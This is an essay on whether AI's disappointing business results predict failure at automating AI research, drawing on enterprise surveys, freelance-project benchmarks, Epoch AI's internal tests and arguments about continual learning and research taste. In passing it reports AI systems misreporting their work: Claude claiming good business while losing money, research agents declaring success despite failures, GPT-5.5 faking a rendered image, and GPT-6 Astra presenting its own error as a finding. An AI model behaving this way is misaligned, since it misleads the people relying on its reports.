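# Whether failures of AI in the broad economy predict failures at automating AI research

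## What does it mean to predict research automation from business results?

AI research automation means using AI systems to build better AI: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. The leading AI companies are all working towards it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI agents (language models that act on a computer over many steps) now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. How much further this goes matters because better AI could do more research, and more research could produce better AI.

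Many ordinary companies that use AI have gained less from it than they expected from its test scores. AI's business results are these measured gains, or the lack of them. Some people infer that whatever went wrong in business will also go wrong in AI research. Others reply that AI research is unusual work and that a shop or a law firm is a poor guide to it. Direct tests of AI on research would be a better guide than business results, but according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the evidence on open-ended research is thin because most tests use narrow tasks with checkable answers. As a result, much of the evidence people argue from comes from business.

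### A shop and a laboratory

*A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, published by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in July 2025, describes how Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for a month that year. Claude started with $1,000 and lost money. It priced speciality items below cost, and it sold metal cubes at a loss while reporting that business was good. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of the customers. When staff questioned this, Claude acknowledged the problem and planned to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

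The model is long out of date, but the episode is still useful for practising diagnosis. A *shared fault* is a weakness in the model that affects any kind of work it does. A *local obstacle* is a problem specific to the workplace, such as poor data, old procedures or legal review. The returning discount looks like a shared fault, because the model made a plan and then failed to keep to it, with no lawyer or ancient database in the way. But one could argue that a better note-keeping system would have fixed the problem, which would make the shop's lack of one a local obstacle.

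Researchers in an AI laboratory work in a cycle. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a small change in a model's design would let it learn more from the same computing power. The researcher then writes and debugs the code, prepares data for training and testing, and compares small models trained with and without the change. Small training runs can be enough to make major discoveries. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight chips in a few days, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024).

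If the small experiment looks promising, the researcher forecasts how the change will do in a large model and tests the forecast with a larger run. The forecast uses scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Large runs are harder to manage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening during the run, often by rule of thumb. Researchers then use the outcome to choose the next question. Each cycle uses *experiment compute*, the computing power for testing ideas. This compute is scarce, and a badly chosen question wastes it even when the code is perfect.

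At most leading AI companies, research scientists and research engineers share the work of AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and allocate compute, while research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering.

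### Three faults and three advantages

People often blame weak business results on the same three faults. One is unreliability. AI makes mistakes, often with complete confidence, and they compound over a long task. A system that gets 99% of steps right will finish 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), unless something catches its errors along the way. Another is weak *long-horizon coherence*, the ability to keep a project on course for days or weeks without human correction. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (October 2025), which draws on expert interviews, lists both among the barriers to automating most mental work.

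The third is a lack of *unwritten knowledge*, the things experienced staff know about their work that nobody has recorded. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model for this would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses the difficulty. The model would have to suit the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and the next small task would need another model, whereas a person just picks these things up. Patel thinks models lack *continual learning*, lasting improvement from experience on the job. Without it, a model improves only when its maker retrains it, and until then it has only its existing training and whatever somebody supplies for the task.

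AI research has a lot of unwritten knowledge too. Aschenbrenner heard from an intern at a leading lab who kept suggesting experiments whose results a senior researcher said he could already predict. Years of tinkering with models had taught the researcher things that weren't in any paper.

On the other side, AI research has three supposed advantages. The best known is *checkable feedback*, a quick, cheap and trustworthy signal of whether a piece of work succeeded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment loop that depends on it. An agent changes a training script, runs it for a fixed number of minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and undoes it if the score got worse, then logs the result and tries something else. An unreliable agent can still make progress this way because it can find and discard each bad idea within minutes,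 although the score doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking.

AI research is also digital work, with no patients, warehouses or test tubes, and the people using AI for it are experts. Toner and colleagues say researchers at AI companies have two advantages. They know the models well enough to give them tasks they are good at, and the companies naturally shape new models around the work their own staff do. None of this helps much with long-horizon coherence, except to the extent that a project can be divided into short, checked steps.

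### The inference, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the pessimistic inference goes like this:

1. AI has disappointed in business.
2. The cause is a shared fault.
3. AI research needs the very ability that is missing.
4. So AI research will resist automation.

Optimists about research automation can mostly accept that AI has disappointed in business, though Toner and colleagues call the evidence on economy-wide productivity mixed rather than bad. Patel relies on this disappointment more than most but makes an exception for coding. That exception is awkward for pessimists because so much of AI research is coding.

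The claim about the cause is more disputed. The usual objection is that companies take a long time to absorb any new technology, so slow gains reflect local obstacles. Patel calls this "cope". He argues, borrowing from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy at once, and that a truly capable AI should find it even easier because it could read a company's entire message archive in minutes. I think the comparison is a good argument against blaming old procedures for everything, but it is weaker on legal review and access to data, since a firm may withhold from an AI what it would give a new employee.

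Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, offers a different cause in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He argues that AI companies care most about automating their own research, so they have focused on coding and left most other jobs for later. On this account, models lack skills that businesses need, but the missing skills would not hold them back in research. Patel, by contrast, notes that the companies pay to train models to use spreadsheets and web browsers, which suggests to him that they expect their models to keep learning poorly on their own.

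Aschenbrenner disputes the claim that research needs the missing ability. He describes the researcher's job as fairly straightforward (read, have an idea, test it, interpret the result, repeat) and notes that people can do all of it on a computer, so AI can fail at many other jobs and still automate this one. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues instead that research jobs in general depend on agency, coherence over long projects and coordination with other people. It predicts that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can take over research.

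A small study gives the pessimists some support. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents try four times to produce a machine learning paper from start to finish, and three attempts failed. The agents lost track of context on long tasks, lacked knowledge of the field and declared success despite obvious failures, much as Claude did with its metal cubes. Four attempts with the models of the time cannot show how common such failures are, but they show that the same kinds of fault can occur in both business and research.

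The argument also assumes that the shared fault will last, though its defenders seldom say so. If the next generation of models lacks the fault, it would explain past business results but would not predict whether those models will fail at automating research.

### Three outcomes that go by one name

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "automation", which covers three different outcomes.

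AI may speed up researchers, which is measured by *uplift*, or how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Paleka lists tasks where AI could provide uplift, such as turning instructions into code, checking for bugs and flagging experiments that go wrong. A model can do these without any research judgement because the researcher supplies it. He concludes that tests of how well AI does research alone are a poor guide to how fast a lab is accelerating. For the same reason, failures of unsupervised AI in business are a poor guide to that acceleration.

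AI may run projects alone. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, describes five levels of automation in experiments. At the fourth level, which fits this outcome, people set the objectives and resource limits, and the AI plans, runs, repairs and analyses one experiment after another. The office shop bears most directly on this case, because the model there also had a goal and a budget and worked on its own.

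At the scale's fifth level, AI replaces researchers entirely, choosing the questions as well as answering them. This is by far the hardest level to reach, because one missing ability is enough to keep people in the process. Aschenbrenner himself accepts that if AI automates 70% of a job, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. If the tasks are done one after another and AI does its share instantly, the whole job goes at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). Business results that revealed AI's lasting inability to learn on the job would therefore be strong evidence against full replacement, but hardly any evidence against a useful speed-up.

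By September 2026, at least one company was using AI for much more than help with code. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments under human direction. Since people still directed the experiments, AI had not fully replaced them.

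### How far business results can move a forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much, or how little, the inference can deliver. Suppose that a forecaster who has not yet seen any business results gives a 50% chance that a shared fault is the main thing holding AI back at work, and a 50% chance that local obstacles are. Disappointing results have a probability of 0.9 if the fault is shared. They have a probability of 0.6 if the obstacles are local, since bad data and slow procedures disappoint people too. The results come in, and they disappoint. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of a shared fault:

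(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

Now suppose that research automation fails with probability 0.8 if the fault is shared and 0.3 if the obstacles are local. The overall chance of failure was

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

and it becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

The companies' disappointing results moved the forecast by only five percentage points, because such results were likely under both hypotheses. Good results would have been far more informative. They have a probability of only 0.1 under a shared fault and 0.4 under local obstacles, so they would have cut the chance of a shared fault to 20% and the chance of failure to 40%.

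The two sides dispute different numbers in this forecast. Patel's point about immigrants implies that 0.6 is too high, because a capable worker would get around most local obstacles. Lowering it to 0.2 raises the chance of a shared fault to 82% and the chance of failure to 71%. Aschenbrenner's case for treating AI research as an exception would instead lower the 0.8. If it fell to 0.3, business results would have no effect on the forecast. Their effect also depends on how failure is defined. If "failure" means that AI does not even speed researchers up, the forecaster might put its probability at 0.1 with a shared fault and 0.05 without one, and the disappointing results would then raise the forecast only from 7.5% to 8%.

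Real disputes are messier because shared faults and local obstacles can operate together, and nobody knows the probabilities. But Toner and colleagues found the same problem at their workshop, where each camp's assumptions let it explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where they predict different results, such as when a company removes its local obstacles and then checks whether the AI improves.

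## Why do companies gain less from AI than its test scores suggest?

Weak business results from AI predict failures in automating AI research only if the same cause is present in both, so the cause matters more to a forecast than the size of the shortfall. But we should get the size right first, because the best-known figure is misleading.

### How large the shortfall is

Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of companies' AI pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and that the vast majority stalled. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

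The 5% refers to AI tools for particular tasks, such as contract analysis. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had used one successfully. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so the failure rate was closer to 75% than to the 95% in the headlines. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations having piloted one and 40% having used one successfully. The study also defined success more loosely than Fortune did. It counted a tool as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers warned that organisations might define success differently.

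*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Much of the use was light, with the executives themselves averaging 1.5 hours a week. A firm that uses AI mainly to draft text won't learn much about what AI can and cannot do.

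Workers are more likely to report that AI benefits them than that it benefits their employers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive. Only 37% credited it with any of their organisation's earnings, about the same percentage as a year earlier. Workers may overrate their own gains, or the gains may be real but wasted, for instance when a report that takes an hour to write instead of a day still waits a week for approval.

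### What the companies blame

Challapally and colleagues name two different main causes. Early in their report, they call learning the core barrier, because most AI tools don't retain feedback, adapt to their surroundings or improve with use. Later, they call organisational design the dominant barrier. The first answer favours their own project, NANDA, whose framework they recommend as one of the remedies. The complaints they collected are more useful than their conclusions about the cause.

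A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool preferred to draft with ChatGPT, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. Her trouble with the tool was specific to that product, which put a decent model inside rigid software. But she wouldn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts either, because it repeated its mistakes and didn't learn from her edits. That problem seems to be shared across products, because it persisted when she switched.

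In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) of Stanford blame organisations almost entirely, writing that "the difference was never the AI model". They interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations. Asked what had been hardest to fix, interviewees cited managing change, data quality or redesigning processes in 77% of their answers. Some 61% of the projects followed at least one earlier failure. In 42% of the projects, the company could have swapped its AI model for another without any loss.

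In one of their cases, a US logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone, and seven employees did nothing but process them. Before AI could take over, staff had to clear out hundreds of redundant templates. Experts then checked thousands of the system's outputs and explained every mistake, while the company's president followed progress each week. The templates were a local obstacle. The need for explanations is harder to classify, because a new clerk would also need correcting, though presumably less often.

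Pereira and colleagues chose only deployments that had been in steady use for at least three months and had measurable benefits. They acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common success is. It also limits what they can conclude about causes, because it excludes projects whose task was beyond the model. For example, they report that security requirements ended none of the projects, but this would be true of any sample that included only surviving projects.

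MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) describes a two-year field study in which Katherine Kellogg and two colleagues followed an academic medical centre and a corporate law firm. Both gave staff training and a secure place to experiment with AI. The researchers found no meaningful difference between them in the technology available, the regulatory constraints or how well AI suited the problems. The medical centre ended up with 141 AI applications in use across the organisation, while the law firm had three, and more than 80% of the experts working on the firm's AI projects had dropped out.

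Kellogg and her colleagues attribute the difference to support. At the medical centre, AI work counted towards promotion and technical specialists helped with important projects. At the law firm, many participants said the work went unnoticed in reviews and pay decisions. But with only two organisations, other explanations are possible. The lawyers' legal research may have been harder for AI than the medical teams' discharge summaries, because it required finding the right material, whereas the facts for a discharge summary are already in the patient's record.

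A more general problem with both studies is that their organisations could all buy much the same models, so the models could hardly explain why one organisation did better than another. If every student sits an exam with the same faulty calculator, the differences between their marks will come from the students, yet a better calculator might raise every mark. Comparisons between firms can therefore show that organisation matters, but they can't rule out that the model matters too.

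A more reliable AI would also have spared the lawyers much of the work that wore them out. They had to find out by trial and error what AI could do reliably, review its outputs with other departments and adjust their applications whenever the models changed. Management decided whether they got time and credit for this work. So a fault shared by all users of a model and an obstacle within one firm can jointly cause a disappointing result, and removing either one might prevent it.

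Many firms have done neither. Executives told the Axios reporter Emily Peck for *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) that most companies had given workers AI tools without working out what to do next.

### Paid projects without the company

A freelance project can be done largely outside the client's organisation. The client supplies a brief and some files, and nobody has to redesign a department or persuade the legal team. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 such projects, mostly past work that Upwork freelancers sold to the researchers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

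In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the newest results, from July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these success rates:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The best AI in the July test failed on about 84% of projects, even though the test involved almost no organisation that could have caused the failures. This is good evidence that local obstacles are not the only reason companies gain less from AI than its test scores suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

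Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise since 2025. The Center also gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications and a larger budget. It added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for revision, which it found especially useful because AI agents tend to overrate their own output. A company that used Fable 5 without this setup would probably get worse results, and could mistake the effect of leaving out the second agent for a limit of the model.

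The 2025 evaluators also recorded why they rejected work. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had several of these problems. Typical failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A person would have noticed either problem on opening the file. The researchers attribute many of the failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work.

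Newer models still have this problem. One 2026 project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. Using AI to check the work is also risky. An AI judge tried by the Center accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted.

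The results give less support to another common explanation, that agents lose track of what they are doing on long projects. If that were the main cause of failure, agents should have done worse on projects that take people longer. Instead, the Center found that success rose slightly with project length. The kind of work mattered more than how long it would take a person. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

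The overall score is hard to apply to AI research because many of the projects involve design, animation, architecture or 3D modelling, while the 2025 agents did comparatively well at writing reports, collecting data and coding interactive charts. The test also leaves out back-end development, the programming behind a website or application, because the evaluation platform couldn't display it. Drawing an engagement ring badly wouldn't matter in AI research, but failing to notice that a file is empty would cause problems in any job.

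A high score on the Remote Labor Index would also be limited evidence of how well AI can do real jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's projects are well defined and self-contained. Real jobs also involve working out what the client wants, and the index excludes projects that require talking to a client.

### Why a good score can be worth little

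Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to AI research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, then marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra does much better on standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

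Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference, including that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. At Epoch, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No office procedure caused that mistake, and a researcher who made it could waste a lot of experiment compute.

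A score of 65% also makes the work sound more useful than it is. Epoch would reject or revise every one of those pieces if an employee submitted it. Suppose an employer has ten requirements and accepts only work that meets all of them. If AI has an independent 0.65 probability of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1.3% of the time (0.65^10). This rises to 35% at a probability of 0.9 and 82% at 0.98. Real requirements aren't independent, and people can repair a flawed draft. But the example shows how test scores can climb for years while employers see little benefit, and how the benefit can then arrive quickly.

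Failed attempts cost money too. At Fable 5's success rate, a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails would avoid the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time. The average fee in the Remote Labor Index is $633, so the expected saving is about $100 per project (0.158 × $633), if success doesn't depend on the fee. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an attempt cost that much, the client would lose money by trying AI, even before paying anyone to check the result. A company in this position could gain nothing from AI even if the AI were capable and its managers were sensible.

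### Would a capable AI fit in at once?

Patel compares AI models with skilled immigrants to argue that adoption is slow because the models aren't capable enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, whereas a firm could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. He argues that if models were as capable as people, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

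The organisational reply is that companies must spend far more on adopting new technology than on buying it. Pereira and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others, who found that companies spend up to $10 on retraining and redesigning work for every $1 they spend on the technology itself. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. On this view, immigrants are a poor comparison because firms paid long ago to design their contracts, management, training and security rules around human workers. A defender of Patel could answer that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to work within those arrangements, or do most of the redesigning itself.

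The medical centre and the law firm support the organisational reply, since they got very different results from similar technology. Testing Patel's side would mean keeping the organisation the same and improving the model, which Epoch did on a very small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adoption followed quickly once the model was good enough, but this is only one task, at an organisation that studies AI.

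McKinsey's surveys seem to be evidence against Patel's view. Models improved a great deal between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of respondents who credited AI with any earnings hardly changed. If capability were the only obstacle, that share should have risen. Patel's supporters could reply that most of AI's work was still below the standard employers accept, so better models would make little difference until their work met it.

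The evidence supports a weaker claim than Patel's. Current models lack abilities that a good employee has, as the freelance projects show. But slow adoption is also part of the reason, because some organisations get much more than others from the same technology. The immigrant argument is strongest as a prediction about an AI that can do everything a skilled person can, which no company has had yet.

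### Is "failure" still the right word?

Patel also based a conclusion on revenue, writing in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) smaller than knowledge workers' wages, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If those wages total $30 trillion, that implies revenue of only $3 billion.

The gap was already smaller than that. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That implies revenue of about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $14 billion a year. Wages of $30 trillion are about 2,100 times as large, a little over three orders of magnitude.

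The gap between wages and AI revenue has since shrunk further. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The same wages are 300 times that. The revenue total depends partly on how companies count sales through partners. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the way these sales were counted had inflated a widely quoted figure for OpenAI. But even if Todd's total were double the true figure, wages would be 600 times revenue, not 10,000 times.

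Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. Revenue has approached that level years early. His broader point still holds, because $100 billion is only a third of 1% of $30 trillion, far too little to count as replacing human workers.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If AI did a job for a tenth of the wage, $100 billion of revenue would represent $1 trillion of work, or about 3% of the wage total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they spent on it. But some revenue comes from leisure use, and some from company pilots that produce no benefit.

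Most attempts to hand AI a whole freelance project still fail, but AI in business as a whole can no longer be called a failure. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. Job cuts are a poor test of success, so it is only weak evidence of failure that, in official UK figures reported by The Next Web (2026), just 4% of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount. A more accurate premise for the pessimistic argument is that companies have gained less from AI than its test scores suggested, with the largest gains going to a minority. Only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents called AI's impact significant and credited it with at least 5% of earnings.

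### The reported causes, sorted

Some of the causes below count as unclear because they combine a weakness in the model with a decision by the company. Others are weaknesses in the model alone but may affect only certain kinds of work.

| Reported cause | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not check its own work, or overrates it | Shared fault | It appeared in freelance projects and in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, with no company procedure to blame. |
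| AI does not learn from corrections | Shared fault | The lawyer interviewed by Challapally and colleagues had this problem with ChatGPT itself. Better record-keeping might reduce it. |
| Poor judgement in open-ended tasks | Shared fault | Hong and colleagues saw it in both graphic design and research. |
| Poor visual and 3D work | Unclear | The weakness belongs to the model, but AI research seldom needs the skill. |
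| Losing track of long projects | Unclear | Success on the *Remote Labor Index* did not fall with project length, but the projects were self-contained. |
| Messy data and redundant procedures | Local obstacle | The logistics company had to clear out its old templates whatever model it used. |
| Resistance from legal, HR, risk and compliance staff | Local obstacle | It was the most frequent kind of resistance that Pereira and colleagues found, and it depends on the employer's rules. |
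| Rigid products built around a good model | Local obstacle | The lawyer got better drafts from ChatGPT than from a tool said to use the same technology. |
| Staff unwilling to adopt new tools | Unclear | They may dislike change, or they may have noticed that the output is poor. |
| Unrewarded work to make AI usable | Unclear | Unreliable AI creates the work, and managers decide whether to support it, as in the MIT Sloan study. |
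| High running costs | Unclear | About 20% of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said costs limited their use of AI. Research also uses costly computing power, but an AI company does not pay itself the retail price. |

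## Does AI research need the same unwritten knowledge and range of skills as other work?

Models' failure to learn from corrections and their poor judgement on open-ended tasks predict trouble automating AI research only if that research requires the abilities models lack. Dwarkesh Patel thinks it does, because almost all skilled work involves learning on the job. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI reach a similar conclusion from the range of skills that research requires.

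### Learning on the job

Patel's (2025) argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* grew out of more than a hundred hours he spent building AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with the audience and what he liked, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions.

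The models did improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. He argues that no beginner could play Charlie Parker just from reading the notes, however good they became.

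In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel extends the argument to whole jobs. Recognising macrophages on one lab's slides is a single small task, but he says people do a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge. These tasks change from one day to the next, and training a model for each would cost more than it saved.

The same could be true of an AI researcher, who may rely on knowledge that a model lacks when it starts a new session. A researcher deciding whether to test a new mixture of training data might remember that a colleague tried something similar in the spring and that the gain disappeared in a larger run. She might distrust small improvements on one of the team's tests because she knows it gives higher scores to longer answers. She might also feel that the idea isn't worth a week of the team's computing power, even if she couldn't fully explain why.

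Somebody could have written down the failed experiment and the flaw in the test in a few sentences. The feeling about the idea is harder to put into words, like knowing how to play the saxophone. Patel's argument is much stronger for knowledge that people can't write down than for knowledge they haven't written down.

Patel sometimes conflates the two. For example, he complains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests explaining the reason in a comment next to the code, as human programmers do. Patel himself expects written summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, since software is already text. This is a large concession for AI research, because so much of that work is software.

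### Research judgement

Researchers call the part of their skill that is hard to write down "taste". *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, defines it as the intuition and judgement behind a researcher's decisions. *My Research Process*, an AI researcher's account of his own methods, describes its fastest form as a gut feeling that a direction is promising or likely to waste time.

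Taste is valuable because experiment compute is scarce. If a team has enough compute to run 100 experiments a month and 5% of its ideas work, it will find five improvements a month. A team with better taste, whose ideas work 10% of the time, will find ten, as many as the first team would find with twice the compute.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

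Scores from other researchers matched these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and none of the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, did clearly better than guessing. Some of the errors were rather basic. Models changed their choices when the two proposals swapped places, and they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to.

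However, the human figure overstates the researchers' consistency. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the test measures agreement with experienced people, whose preferred experiments might not have worked. If taste is partly personal preference, an AI without it would waste less compute than the gap between 60% and 77% suggests.

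### Would other jobs go first?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over much ordinary work before it takes over research. They argue that research requires more than abstract reasoning. It also takes agency (the ability to pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions), coherence over long projects and the ability to work with many kinds of input, such as images and instrument readings. They think many ordinary jobs need less than this.

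Their worked example is the medical scientist. They judged that only six of 14 tasks from an official US occupational survey, and only one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone.

Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, though. At least three of the eight tasks that failed the test are laboratory work that AI researchers don't do, namely handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating equipment such as electron microscopes. Other tasks do have equivalents in AI research. Planning a study of a disease resembles planning a series of experiments, and investigating the disease's cause resembles working out why a model behaves strangely. Both require agency and coherence, so that part of the argument still holds.

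Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer or a person's physical presence. AI research has almost no physical tasks apart from looking after the hardware, and researchers can do much of their computer work through code and typed commands instead of menus and buttons.

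Without the physical tasks, the predicted order of automation no longer follows, because the order depends on which skills each job needs and not only on how many. Erdil and Barnett mention retail workers and estate agents as examples of more common jobs, but an AI that can't stack a shelf or show a buyer round a house might still be able to do everything an AI researcher does.

A narrower version of Erdil and Barnett's claim is more plausible. Research probably demands more agency than most desk jobs and the ability to stay coherent for longer, so if AI improves evenly, it should automate those jobs first. But AI companies might not improve it evenly, since they have a strong reason to train models for their own work. When Erdil and Barnett discuss AI research, they mostly argue instead that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress even if AI supplied all the researchers.

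### Which research tasks depend on unwritten knowledge?

A list of what AI researchers do would be more useful than a list for medical scientists. The official US survey has an entry for computer research scientists, but it describes their work so vaguely that almost anything an engineer does would fit. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks from across the research cycle in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that involve taste, because people disagree about those.

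They rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks of the task, and a person makes the decisions and joins the chunks. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

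At levels 2 and 3 of the scale, the model can do without most unwritten knowledge because the person has it. At level 4, the person still supplies it, but only by noticing when something has gone wrong. The AI needs to have the knowledge itself only at level 5. Patel's argument is therefore mainly about the last step of the scale, although a model that needs constant correction may never reach level 4 either.

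Some tasks need far more unwritten knowledge than others. The tasks below come from Epoch AI's article, but the other two columns are an interpretation and not part of its ratings.

| Task | What an experienced person knows | Could somebody write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Why the existing code looks the way it does | Mostly, in comments and documents |
| Keeping a large computing cluster healthy | Which faults recur and how to recover from them | Mostly, and logs record much of it already |
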